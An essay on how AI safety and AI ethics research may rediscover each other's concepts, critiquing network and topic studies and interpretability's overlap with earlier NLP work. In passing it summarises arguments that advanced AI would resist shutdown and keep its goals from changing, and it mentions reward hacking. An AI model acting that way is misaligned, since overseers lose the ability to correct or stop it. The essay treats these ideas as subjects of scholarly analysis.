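# How AI safety and AI ethics reinvent each other's concepts without citing them

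## What counts as reinventing a concept, and who are the two communities?

Reinvention is developing a concept that another group has already published, without knowing or citing the earlier work. For example, "cumulative advantage" and "preferential attachment" are well-known terms for a process in which whatever already has a large share tends to get more, an idea that people seem to have reached more than once. The same thing may be happening between the neighbouring fields of AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing accidents, escaping control or doing catastrophic harm. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems in use.

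Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis* traces how one model got two names. Herbert Simon wanted to explain why a few words in a book occur very often and most occur rarely. In his model the book grows word by word. With probability α the next word is new. Otherwise it repeats an old one, so the overall probability that the next word is a given old word is (1 − α)K/N, where K is the number of times that word has occurred among the N words so far. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price used the model for citations to scientific papers and proposed the name cumulative advantage. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert arrived at the model again and called it preferential attachment.

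In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four ways in which AI safety and AI ethics can deal with the tensions between them. In one, compartmentalized coexistence, the two groups attend the same conferences and standards meetings but talk past each other, or split the work so cleanly that nobody looks at how the pieces interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add, in a single sentence, that this can encourage researchers in one field to rediscover concepts from the other without citing its papers. The worry is plausible, but they give no worked example there. The documents they go on to analyse are titles and abstracts, which don't show who cited whom, so their analysis can't establish how often this happens.

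### Two fields and a disputed border

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the two fields as differing mostly in emphasis. Safety researchers study what happens once AI systems become capable enough to rival humanity for control, and how to keep such systems from pursuing goals that conflict with human values. Ethicists study problems with the technology people already use, such as biased decisions and their effect on social justice, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property, and the energy that models consume. Häggström is a mathematician who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side, so he writes about AI ethics from a neighbouring field.

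The early safety texts he relies on are works of theory, chiefly a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In their framework, a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and nearly any goal would give it reason to avoid being switched off, gather resources and keep its goal from changing. These arguments are about machines that nobody has built yet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that the safety papers they collected also tend to look ahead, while the ethics papers deal more with injustice and tangible harm.

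AI ethics has two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Both began in 2018, though the subject is older. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected the field's papers from the conference proceedings, 937 from FAccT and 833 from AIES. Safety papers were harder to collect because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. They started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and small non-profit institutes. They left out blog posts, which seldom have usable metadata, although they note that safety researchers discuss much of their latest work in preprints and on forums such as LessWrong. Conference proceedings may therefore be the wrong place to look for the origin of a safety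 concept.

*The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses a much broader definition of safety than Häggström does. It counted about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022. The notable clusters it lists include algorithmic fairness and gender bias as well as data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), so a fairness paper counts as a safety paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety corpus is about a seventeenth of the size. The periods and methods differ, but much of the gap presumably comes from the definition. Häggström recalls that even the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had gone to OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, admitted that only months earlier he had thought the two communities' names were near synonyms.

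The number of cross-field reinventions depends on where the fields' boundaries are drawn. If fairness is part of safety, a safety researcher who repeats a fairness result is repeating something from her own field, so the count drops even though nobody wrote or read anything different. Individual cases are less affected, because we don't have to assign either paper to a field before asking whether the later paper cites the earlier one and whether its authors knew of it.

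### What a citation does

Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that references serve two functions. First, they lead readers to the source, where readers can judge the claim for themselves and find related material that the citing author did not use. Second, they credit the scientist who did the work. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them, and in return they receive acknowledgement from the people who use the work. In Merton's view, this recognition is the only property right a scientist has in a discovery, and a reference confers it even when the citing author rejects the claim.

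Plagiarism is using someone else's work and concealing it. Reinvention differs because a researcher who never saw the earlier paper has taken nothing from it. But her readers still get no reference to the earlier work or to the objections others raised against it.

Independent repetition is also very common, if Merton is right. He called a finding that two or more scientists make independently a "multiple", and in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) he claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery with only one discoverer needs special explanation. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton clarified that the discoveries need not be simultaneous, since a scientist may unknowingly repeat a finding made years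 before. He explained multiples by arguing that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are attending to the problem. He could point to a list of about 150 multiples that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled in 1922. He also noted that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of multiples itself over centuries.

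The 1961 claim is hard to refute, because any discovery with a single known author might have had rivals who stopped work when they heard about it. The list of cases supports the weaker claim that scientists often repeat each other without copying. So two papers that share an idea without either citing the other are poor evidence of theft. They may not count as reinvention either. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist, made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and the people who later made them again could hardly have cited him.

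People also stop citing the source of an idea once it becomes common knowledge, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". He thought that many such cases did not really break the rule, because informed colleagues recognise the source anyway. But a LessWrong reader may not recognise a source that is obvious to everyone at FAccT, and may then credit the idea to whoever mentioned it last.

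The effect is hard to measure. In *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, McCain (2012) examined 1,040 articles that use some variant of the phrase "evolutionarily stable strategies", a biological term for ways of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population has adopted them. The term goes back to a small set of publications associated with John Maynard Smith. McCain first used database records to count the articles that listed none of these publications. Their share peaked at 62 per cent in 2002 and was 53 per cent in 2008. She then looked at the passages where the phrase occurs and counted only the articles that attached no citation to it at all. These percentages were lower and showed no clear pattern. Some authors had cited someone other than the originator for the idea, and a search of reference lists for the originator's name misses those citations.

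### How to judge a case

Psychologists call it the jangle fallacy when people take two things to be different because their names differ, and the jingle fallacy when people take two things to be the same because they share a name. Truman Kelley named the jangle fallacy in a 1927 book on educational measurement. For example, some tests of "emotional intelligence" measure only personality or ordinary IQ, so anyone who believes they measure something new commits the jangle fallacy. People can easily commit the jingle fallacy with "AI safety", because ETO uses the name for a wide range of work and Häggström uses it for only a small part of that range.

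For a claim of reinvention between the two fields, four questions need an answer:

1. Is the concept still the same after one translates it into the other field's terms?
2. Had someone published the earlier work, and could the later authors have found it?
3. Does the later work cite it?
4. Is there evidence that the later authors reached the idea independently?

The translation is usually the hard part, as an example from Simkin and Roychowdhury shows. In the 1920s the statistician Udny Yule modelled the growth of biological genera. In his model, each species produces new species of the same genus at one rate, and each genus produces new genera at another. If each occurrence of a word in Simon's book is treated as a species, and each distinct word as a genus, Simon's model nearly becomes Yule's. The match would be exact if new genera arose in proportion to the number of species, but in Yule's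 model they arise in proportion to the number of genera.

This seemingly small difference changes the predictions. Both versions yield a power law, in which the share of genera with n species falls off roughly as n to the power −γ for large n. In Yule's version γ equals 1 + g/s, and in the modified version 2 + g/s. The data Yule wanted to explain required a γ of around 1.5, which the modified version can't produce because its γ always exceeds 2. Recovering Yule's original result requires letting α shrink as the book grows, a variant Simon also worked out. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that, with that adjustment, the two models are two ways of looking at the same thing. They call David Champernowne's model of incomes "similar, but not identical". In that model, people move up and down between income classes with fixed probabilities, which also yields a power law but by a different mechanism.

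Few concepts in AI safety or AI ethics come with equations that can be compared like this, so we have to compare what each concept applies to, what is supposed to cause the problem and what would count as fixing it. This takes more judgement and makes it easier for partisans of either field to see the resemblance they were hoping for.

The remaining questions are more a matter of record. The second rules out cases like Cavendish's but is harder to apply to forum posts, which are public but which a researcher may never think to search. The third requires reading the later paper's reference list and, given McCain's result, the passage where the concept appears, in case the credit goes to an intermediary. The fourth will often have no good answer, because a missing citation is equally consistent with ignorance, forgetfulness and a decision to leave the work out. Better evidence is an author's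 own account of where the idea came from, or dates so close together that neither side could have read the other. If the author cited the earlier work in a previous paper, the reinvention was not independent.

The answers lead to one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Same concept? | Does the later work cite the earlier? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvention | Yes | No | Findable earlier work, and evidence that the later authors did not know it |
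| Relabelling | Yes, under a new name | Either way | Nothing about what the authors knew |
| Credited transfer | Yes | Yes | The later authors took the concept from the work they cite |
| Partial match | Only in part | Either way | A stated difference in mechanism, scope or remedy |
| Shared word only | No | Either way | Two concepts that have only the term in common |

The verdicts can overlap. An author who renames a concept and cites its source has both relabelled it and transferred it with credit, and many reinventions will also have a new name. Where nothing shows that the later authors worked independently, the evidence supports only relabelling. For example, Simkin and Roychowdhury's account is enough to call preferential attachment a relabelling, since the model is Simon's and the name is new. They also describe it as a rediscovery, but to enter it in the first row of the table, one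 would still have to check whether the 1999 paper cites Simon or Price.

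## How separate are safety and ethics research?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship and found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what the papers are about and found a good deal of overlap. If both are right, researchers in the two fields could easily repeat each other's work without noticing. But neither pair counted how often papers in one field cite papers in the other, and several of their numbers are weaker evidence than they seem.

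### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover natural language processing, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They excluded preprints because these aren't peer-reviewed and many later reappear as conference papers. Their data therefore lacks much of the newest safety work.

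To find relevant papers, they drew up 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and kept every paper that contained at least one. This let in a lot of unrelated work. In a trial on 225 papers of known type, the false-positive rate was 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. So they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge from the title and abstract whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. The two filters cut the collection to 6,442 papers, about a fifth of them from FAccT and AIES.

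Roytburg and Miller used the terms again to label the papers. A paper's score is the number of safety terms it matches divided by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matches. The 2,874 papers that score 1 are pure safety papers, the 2,959 that score 0 are pure ethics papers, and the remaining 609 are mixed. Each author gets a score in the same way from all of her papers taken together. Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, 78 per cent of all authors, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. They note that their conclusions may therefore fit newcomers less well, and newcomers are presumably the people most likely to miss earlier work.

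That left 4,564 authors, of whom 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed. The mixed group, 51 per cent of the total, had used the vocabulary of both fields. This could count as evidence against a divide, but one mention of "transparency", an ethics term, in an otherwise technical safety paper is enough to classify an author as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a co-authorship network, a graph with a link between any two authors who have written a paper together, and measured its homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose three researchers work on safety and three work on ethics. Everyone has written with everyone else in their own group, which makes six links, and one safety researcher has also written a paper with one ethics researcher, which makes seven. Six of the seven links join members of the same group, so homophily is 86 per cent.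 For safety alone, three of the four links that involve a safety researcher join two safety researchers, so the figure is 75 per cent, and it is the same for ethics. The overall figure is higher than both group figures because the link between the groups is counted only once overall but is included in each group's figure.

In the real network, homophily was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. These figures fit together as they do in the example, so out of every 100 links, about 47 must join two safety authors, 36 two ethics authors and 17 one of each. That leaves no links for the mixed authors, who make up half of the network.

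Roytburg and Miller don't explain what they did with mixed authors, but they can't simply have left them out, because a network of only pure authors would have a homophily of 100 per cent. By the definitions above, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have shared a paper. If all of Cleo's papers contain only safety terms, then so does the one she wrote with Dev, and Dev is not a pure ethics author. Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to the side her score leaned towards. The 83.1 per cent would then describe collaborations between people who lean the same way, although the paper calls them "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

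### What chance would produce

Any network will show some homophily by chance, so we need a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows how much to expect. One way to build it is to keep the links and assign the labels at random. Six people form 15 possible pairs, and with three people under each label, 6 of those pairs match. A link therefore has a 40 per cent chance of joining two people with the same label, well below the 86 per cent in the example. But 2 of the 20 ways to assign the labels give 86 per cent, so a network this small would reach that figure by chance one time in ten. Roytburg and Miller also used a second null model, which keeps the labels and rewires the links at random without changing how many links each person has.

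They report that 83.1 per cent is significantly above chance under both null models. Two groups with these numbers of links would reach only about 51 per cent if they mixed at random. However, shuffling the authors' labels is too weak a test, because the labels of two co-authors both depend partly on the paper they wrote together.

Labelling authors by their papers can make two fields look separate even when there is no divide between them. Suppose each paper's label were decided by coin toss, and each author had three papers and took the majority label. Two co-authors who shared one paper would have the same label 62.5 per cent of the time, and two who shared two papers would have the same label 75 per cent of the time. Shuffling the authors' labels would give about 50 per cent, so we would wrongly conclude that the fields were separate. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and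 then recompute the authors' labels. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the gap between 51 and 83 per cent comes from the method.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. Here each label comes from the paper's own words, so the problem doesn't arise. Homophily was 71.2 per cent, against roughly 52 per cent for random mixing, which is better evidence that authors tend to stay on one side. But for safety papers alone it was only 46.5 per cent, so more than half of the links from safety papers lead to ethics papers. Prolific authors strongly affect this figure, since someone with ten papers creates 45 links. Still, a fair number of people evidently publish on both sides and could carry ideas between them.

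The remaining tests concern chains of co-authors. In the example, Ada reaches Finn in three steps, by way of Cleo and Dev. Roytburg and Miller give the share of pairs who can reach each other in the real network:

| Within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

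Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of cross-group pairs (one safety author and one ethics author) can reach each other, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the group labels were shuffled. The paper interprets this as confirmation of the schism. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors can reach each other, so part of the pattern arises because safety authors are better connected. By seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average of the two groups is no longer statistically significant.

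The chance figure of 21.5 per cent is itself hard to explain. Shuffling labels within a fixed set of people doesn't change which pairs can reach each other, so the chance figure for cross-group pairs should equal the average over all pairs, which is about 18.6 per cent if the table covers the pure authors. The shuffle may also have included the mixed authors, who have probably written more papers and so have more co-authors. Measured against 18.6 per cent, the shortfall is less than two percentage points instead of nearly five.

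The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a small elite. In the six-person example, Cleo and Dev connect the two trios whatever anybody works on, so they would keep most of this role if we shuffled the field labels. When the labels in the real network are shuffled, the top 1 per cent still lie on 52.9 per cent of the paths. Most of the concentration would therefore appear between any two groups of authors picked at random, and only about five percentage points are specific to the divide between safety and ethics. With rewired links, the figure drops to 38.3 per cent, which suggests that this literature as a whole relies on a few well-connected people.

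The evidence that the connection is fragile has a similar weakness. When Roytburg and Miller remove the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths that run through the top 1 per cent falls from 58.0 per cent to zero, but it also falls to zero in both null models. One per cent of 4,564 is about 46 people, so removing 100 presumably removes the whole group. For the top 5 per cent, removing 200 authors lowers the share from 88.1 to 50.8 per cent. The share falls from 86.4 to 47.5 per cent in the null model with shuffled labels, and from 77.0 to 18.3 per cent in the one with rewired links. On these figures, the real network decays slightly less than the first null model and far less than the second, although Roytburg and Miller write that it decays much faster than both.

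In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85 per cent of all bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the table gives this result for authors. This appears to be a slip, and it remains in the version they published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It would be more accurate to quote the figure for authors and to add that shuffled labels give nearly the same number.

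The labels are a bigger problem for studying reinvention than any of these figures. The safety list includes "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a stated objective without doing what the objective was for, and "Goodhart's law", the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If an ethics researcher writes a paper about a hiring model with a badly chosen target, mentioning Goodhart's law moves the paper towards safety, while making the same point without the term leaves it in ethics. Likewise, "explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list. The method therefore can't detect when two papers use different names for the same concept. It puts them on opposite sides and counts them as evidence of distance, even though their authors may be the ones who should have read each other's work.

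### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh avoid part of this problem because they assign a paper to a field by where it appeared or who wrote it. A later revision of their study covers 3,555 papers. They listed the risks that each field studies (60 for ethics, 56 for safety) and the remedies (79 for ethics, 70 for safety). One of the two researchers then read every paper's title and abstract and chose up to three categories, once from the field's own list and once from both fields' lists combined. A paper from FAccT, an ethics conference, counts as overlap if it gets a category from the safety list.

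They discuss seven risks that cross over in this way:

- models that people can't interpret or explain
- wrongly specified requirements for a system
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- missing governance
- poor documentation of data
- data that changes between training and use
- malicious use

The paper plots seven categories, but that number was a choice and doesn't measure how much the fields have in common. Among the remedies, it finds the strongest overlap in methods for learning what people value and prefer. Both fields also use autoencoders, networks that learn a compressed representation of their input. Ethics researchers use them to find bias in what a model has learned, and safety researchers use them to pick out concepts that a person can interpret.

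A shared category is a weak form of similarity, though. Both fields study distribution shift, where data changes between training and use, but safety researchers mostly study whether a system's performance drops, while ethics researchers study whether a model that treated groups fairly stops doing so. A result in one field might apply directly to the other, or it might need a different proof and a different fix, and we can't tell which from the category.

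Evaluation gives a closer match. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote ethics researchers who complain that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. They compare this with a safety paper on probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect, for instance, whether the model represents a sentence as true. The safety researchers found that such a probe may respond to something else, such as whether the sentence contains a negation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider these the same argument, and at a general level they are, since both groups doubt that a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to capture. But psychology and the social sciences already have a name for that doubt, construct validity, and both groups could have learned it there, in which case neither field reinvented the other's concept.

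The labelling also depends on one person's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh randomised the order of the papers and categories to limit bias, but they lacked the time and resources to have someone else repeat the exercise. Someone who hoped to find connections between the fields might assign a shared category more readily, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh both argue for building such connections.

The revision also comes closer than any other study here to counting references between the fields. It used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to check the full text of all but 19 papers for any reference to the other field. The model found none in 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers. By this measure, safety papers are more likely to mention ethics than ethics papers are to mention safety.

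These are counts of papers, however, so a paper that mentions the other field once counts as much as one that cites thirty works from it. It's also unclear how the model judged a safety paper that cites FAccT work on documenting datasets but never uses the word "ethics". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report no separate check of this judgement. They did check the model's scores on 272 papers for how deeply each paper engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing. The later values are weaker evidence that the model's scores are reliable, because the humans had already seen the answers they were checking.

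They use these scores to class 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged, one of their four ways of dealing with the tensions between the fields. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the other side's concerns, but the scores don't show whether a paper left those concerns out on purpose. The class includes papers that cite the other field only in passing, which account for 21 per cent of all ethics papers and 34 per cent of all safety papers. It also includes every paper with no reason to bring up the other field, such as one that proves a theorem about exploration in reinforcement learning.

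Of the 91 papers whose authors engage most with the other field, whether to build on it or to attack it, none deals with robustness to adversarial inputs, although 20 per cent of the disengaged papers do. Researchers in the two fields engage with each other over values and governance, and rarely over technical work. Technical authors seldom argue with anyone's general position, so they will naturally score low on a measure of such arguments. But if researchers in one field repeat results from the other, they are likely to do so with technical concepts, because there is so little open discussion in which somebody could point out the repetition.

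Together, the two studies suggest that reinvention is possible. Suppose a safety researcher studies distribution shift and all of her co-authors work on safety. There may be papers at FAccT on her exact problem, but nobody around her is likely to mention them. I think few people who have worked near either field would find this far-fetched. But researchers also read papers by people they have never written with, and Roytburg and Miller say that they measured social and institutional separation, so ideas may still pass between the fields. The two fields may also study different concepts within each shared topic, or study the same concepts and give proper credit. Neither study rules out these possibilities.

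### Counting the citations

No one seems to have published a count of citations between AI safety and AI ethics. Existing studies count citations between whole disciplines, which are too coarse for this question because computer scientists and philosophers work in both safety and ethics. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) follows citations between AI and other fields from 1950 onwards. It found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Digital Science's *Fragmentation of AI research* maps citations among 172 fields of research between 2014 and 2023.

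Roytburg and Miller considered using citations but decided against it because citation data is noisy, a citation is an imperfect sign of intellectual influence, and citations have a direction, which complicates the analysis of separate communities. Direction is useful for studying reinvention, though, because we need to know which paper came first and whether the later one cited it.

A direct study could start from the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected, which are public and already sorted by field. It would have to add forum posts, and it should put people who publish on both sides in a separate group to avoid guessing where they belong. It would then collect the reference lists and merge the different versions of each work. Otherwise, a citation of a preprint would look like a failure to cite the conference paper.

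To measure how separate the fields are, we can compare how often papers cite relevant work from the other field with how often they cite equally relevant work from their own. A raw count of citations between the fields would be of little use, because most papers in one are irrelevant to most papers in the other. For each paper, we would find the earlier papers in both fields that resemble it most. Suppose a safety paper has 20 close predecessors in safety and cites 4 of them, and has 20 equally close predecessors in ethics and cites 1. The rates are then 20 per cent and 5 per cent. In one paper this could be luck, but a gap of that size over a few thousand papers would be hard to attribute to luck.

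The null model would shuffle the field labels among predecessors that are equally close, equally old and equally well cited. Matching on citations accounts for cumulative advantage, which would otherwise make a field with more famous papers look better known than it is. Running the same count on another pair of neighbouring fields, such as privacy and security research, would help show whether safety and ethics are unusually separate. Researchers in general may cite a neighbouring field only a quarter as often as their own.

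The program that compares texts in this design will tend to miss the cases that matter most, where two papers describe the same concept in different words. People who know both fields would have to list these concept pairs by hand. They should do so before checking who cites whom, because it's tempting to see a match when you already know the citation is missing. They would then have to read the relevant passages as well as the reference lists, which is slow and would cover dozens of pairs at most.

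## Did interpretability researchers repeat earlier work?

The best-documented case of repeated work involves two communities that study the inside of language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how researchers worried about AI risk began this work some years after researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Neither community belongs to AI ethics, so the case is only indirect evidence about the divide between safety and ethics. But one technique in the dispute, which finds the direction that represents a concept inside a model and then changes it, closely resembles a method fairness researchers published in 2016.

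### One name, two communities

"Mechanistic interpretability" refers both to the study of a neural network's internal computations and to the community that formed around it. Chris Olah coined the term, and he and his colleagues at OpenAI first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts about image models. At the time, most interpretability research dealt with image models, and its main tool was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Several studies had raised doubts about these maps, and Olah wanted a name that set his work apart. He was looking for circuits, groups of connected neurons that carry out a recognisable step of the computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that searching for circuits was new in computer vision.

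In 2021, after some of the team had moved to Anthropic, they turned to language models. NLP researchers had been publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about language since at least 2016. They held their first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and by 2020 the main NLP conference had a separate track for it. The newcomers mostly came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums such as LessWrong and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed.

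Once the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers had missed years of earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", referring to the small classifiers described earlier. He later wrote that the line between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". These posts show that people who knew the older work recognised it in the new papers, but they don't show what the newcomers had read.

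Saphra and Wiegreffe write that current research is often "reinventing" the methods of early NLP researchers and "rediscovering their findings". They support this with a long list of parallels and with the history of the two groups. The history makes it plausible that the newer community as a whole did not know the earlier work, but showing that a particular paper reinvented something requires evidence about that paper, and they give little of that. They also come from the older community and cite some of their own papers as precedents, although they credit the newcomers with much of the field's current growth.

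Their most specific example is activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs both prompts and copies one internal activation from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation helps determine which city the model names. Neel Nanda, whose 2022 guide introduced many people to the field, attributed the technique to a paper from the same year on editing facts in language models. Two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. This is a credited transfer, since Nanda didn't claim the idea for his own community, but the credit went to an intermediary, much like the citations McCain found for evolutionarily stable strategies.

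The other parallels are looser. Since 2023, mechanistic researchers have written many papers on sparse autoencoders, which describe each internal state as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse encodings of language since at least 2018. Both groups wanted descriptions with few active parts, but that doesn't show that the earlier methods would have produced the later results. NLP researchers had also described individual attention heads, the components that let a model look back at earlier words. Mechanistic researchers went further and found induction heads, which work with a second head to continue a pattern. After "ABABA", for example, the model finds what followed the previous "A" and predicts "B".

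The forum writers may have been first in at least one case, the logit lens. This method passes a model's intermediate state through its final output layer to show what the model would output if it stopped processing there. Saphra and Wiegreffe group it with probes that mirror the model's own processing. For this idea, they cite the 2020 blog post that introduced the logit lens and an academic paper published two years later.

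### The charges from inside AI safety

In 2023, Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT who posts on the safety forums as scasper, argued more specifically that safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of research. Renaming is the easiest of these to prove, but it still requires showing that the old and new concepts match.

**Superposition and entanglement.** A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one explanation of how this happens: a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features directions that overlap. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the features point 120 degrees apart:

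- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature by multiplying the state by the feature's direction, component by component, and adding up the results (the dot product). If only A is active, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. If A and B are both active, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the reading is only 0.5 for each. Packing features this way therefore works best when few are active at once.

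Entanglement is an older term for representations in which each neuron mixes several factors of the data. Suppose an image varies in size s and brightness b, and two neurons compute s + b and s − b. Both neurons respond to both factors, so they are entangled and, in a loose sense, polysemantic. Nothing is in superposition, because there are only two factors for two neurons and we can recover them exactly. Half the sum of the neurons is s, and half the difference is b. No such formula works for the three features above, because two numbers can't determine three independent ones.

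Polysemanticity is close to a new name for the effect of entanglement on a single neuron, while superposition describes one way that effect can arise. Casper dates the use of "entanglement" in deep learning to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. He also found a closer precedent for the newer terms. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used both "polysemous" and "superposition" for the vectors of words with several meanings. Polysemanticity therefore counts as relabelling, and superposition as a partial match for entanglement.

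Reinvention is unlikely here, because Casper conceded that Olah and his colleagues seemed to know the entanglement literature when they wrote their posts in 2017 and 2020. He objected that they engaged with it too little, but acknowledged that a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. He was more critical of another 2022 paper from the group, which proposed an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete, so that fewer are active together. He thought it made the idea look newer than it was, since even AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous in 2012, had used a form of competition between neurons.

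Later writers have been more careful about the history. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2015 and 2016, before Olah's posts, that observed neurons responding to several kinds of feature, as well as similar findings from neuroscience going back to 2007. It also cites a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton for the broader point that a network's representations need not correspond to its individual neurons. Casper is one of the review's 29 authors.

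**Contrast-consistent search and probing.** An ordinary probe for truth needs statements that somebody has labelled true or false. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained one without such labels. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe on the model's internal states. Exactly one of the two answers must be correct, so the probe's probabilities p₁ and p₂ should add up to 1, and they should not both sit at a half. The training minimises

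(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the first term is 0.01 and the second 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 0.25, so training pushes the probe towards favouring one answer. But 0.2 and 0.9 also score 0.05, so the score doesn't show which answer is true. The method finds a property on which the two answers differ, which could be truth or something else.

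Casper called his objections to this paper nitpicks. He thought "contrastive probing" would have been a better name than "contrast-consistent search", and "self-supervised" a better description than "unsupervised", because somebody has to construct the pairs. He also said that the discussion of related work did not engage with the probing literature, in which others had already trained probes without labels. This is a weak charge of renaming, since Burns and colleagues do call their classifier a probe. Casper also gives no example of an earlier probe with the same training objective, so the method only partly matches earlier work. It is a known tool trained in a new way.

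The missing literature matters in practice because researchers who start probing without it may have to rediscover a known problem. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself, so its success may be weak evidence about the model. They responded with control tasks and limits on probe complexity.

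**Circuit analysis and program synthesis.** Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, often a set of inputs and outputs. Given the inputs 1, 2 and 3 and the outputs 3, 5 and 7, a synthesiser might return "double the input and add 1". The number of possible programs grows quickly with length. With 10 possible instructions, there are 1,000 programs of 3 instructions and 10 billion of 10. Casper argued that someone who explains a network's circuits also has to propose a program that the network might be running, and then test it. If so, circuit analysis shares the difficulty of program synthesis, and researchers who solve small cases by hand have avoided the hard part. He maintained this in the replies to his post, writing that the failure to see the connection had led to unproductive work on toy problems.

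One commenter answered that the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinventing" and "renaming" were much too strong. The commenter also thought understanding small mechanisms can prove useful in ways nobody can predict. Another pointed out that mechanistic interpretability researchers already compared their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which is a closer analogy. Casper replied that those comparisons were only analogies and supplied no methods.

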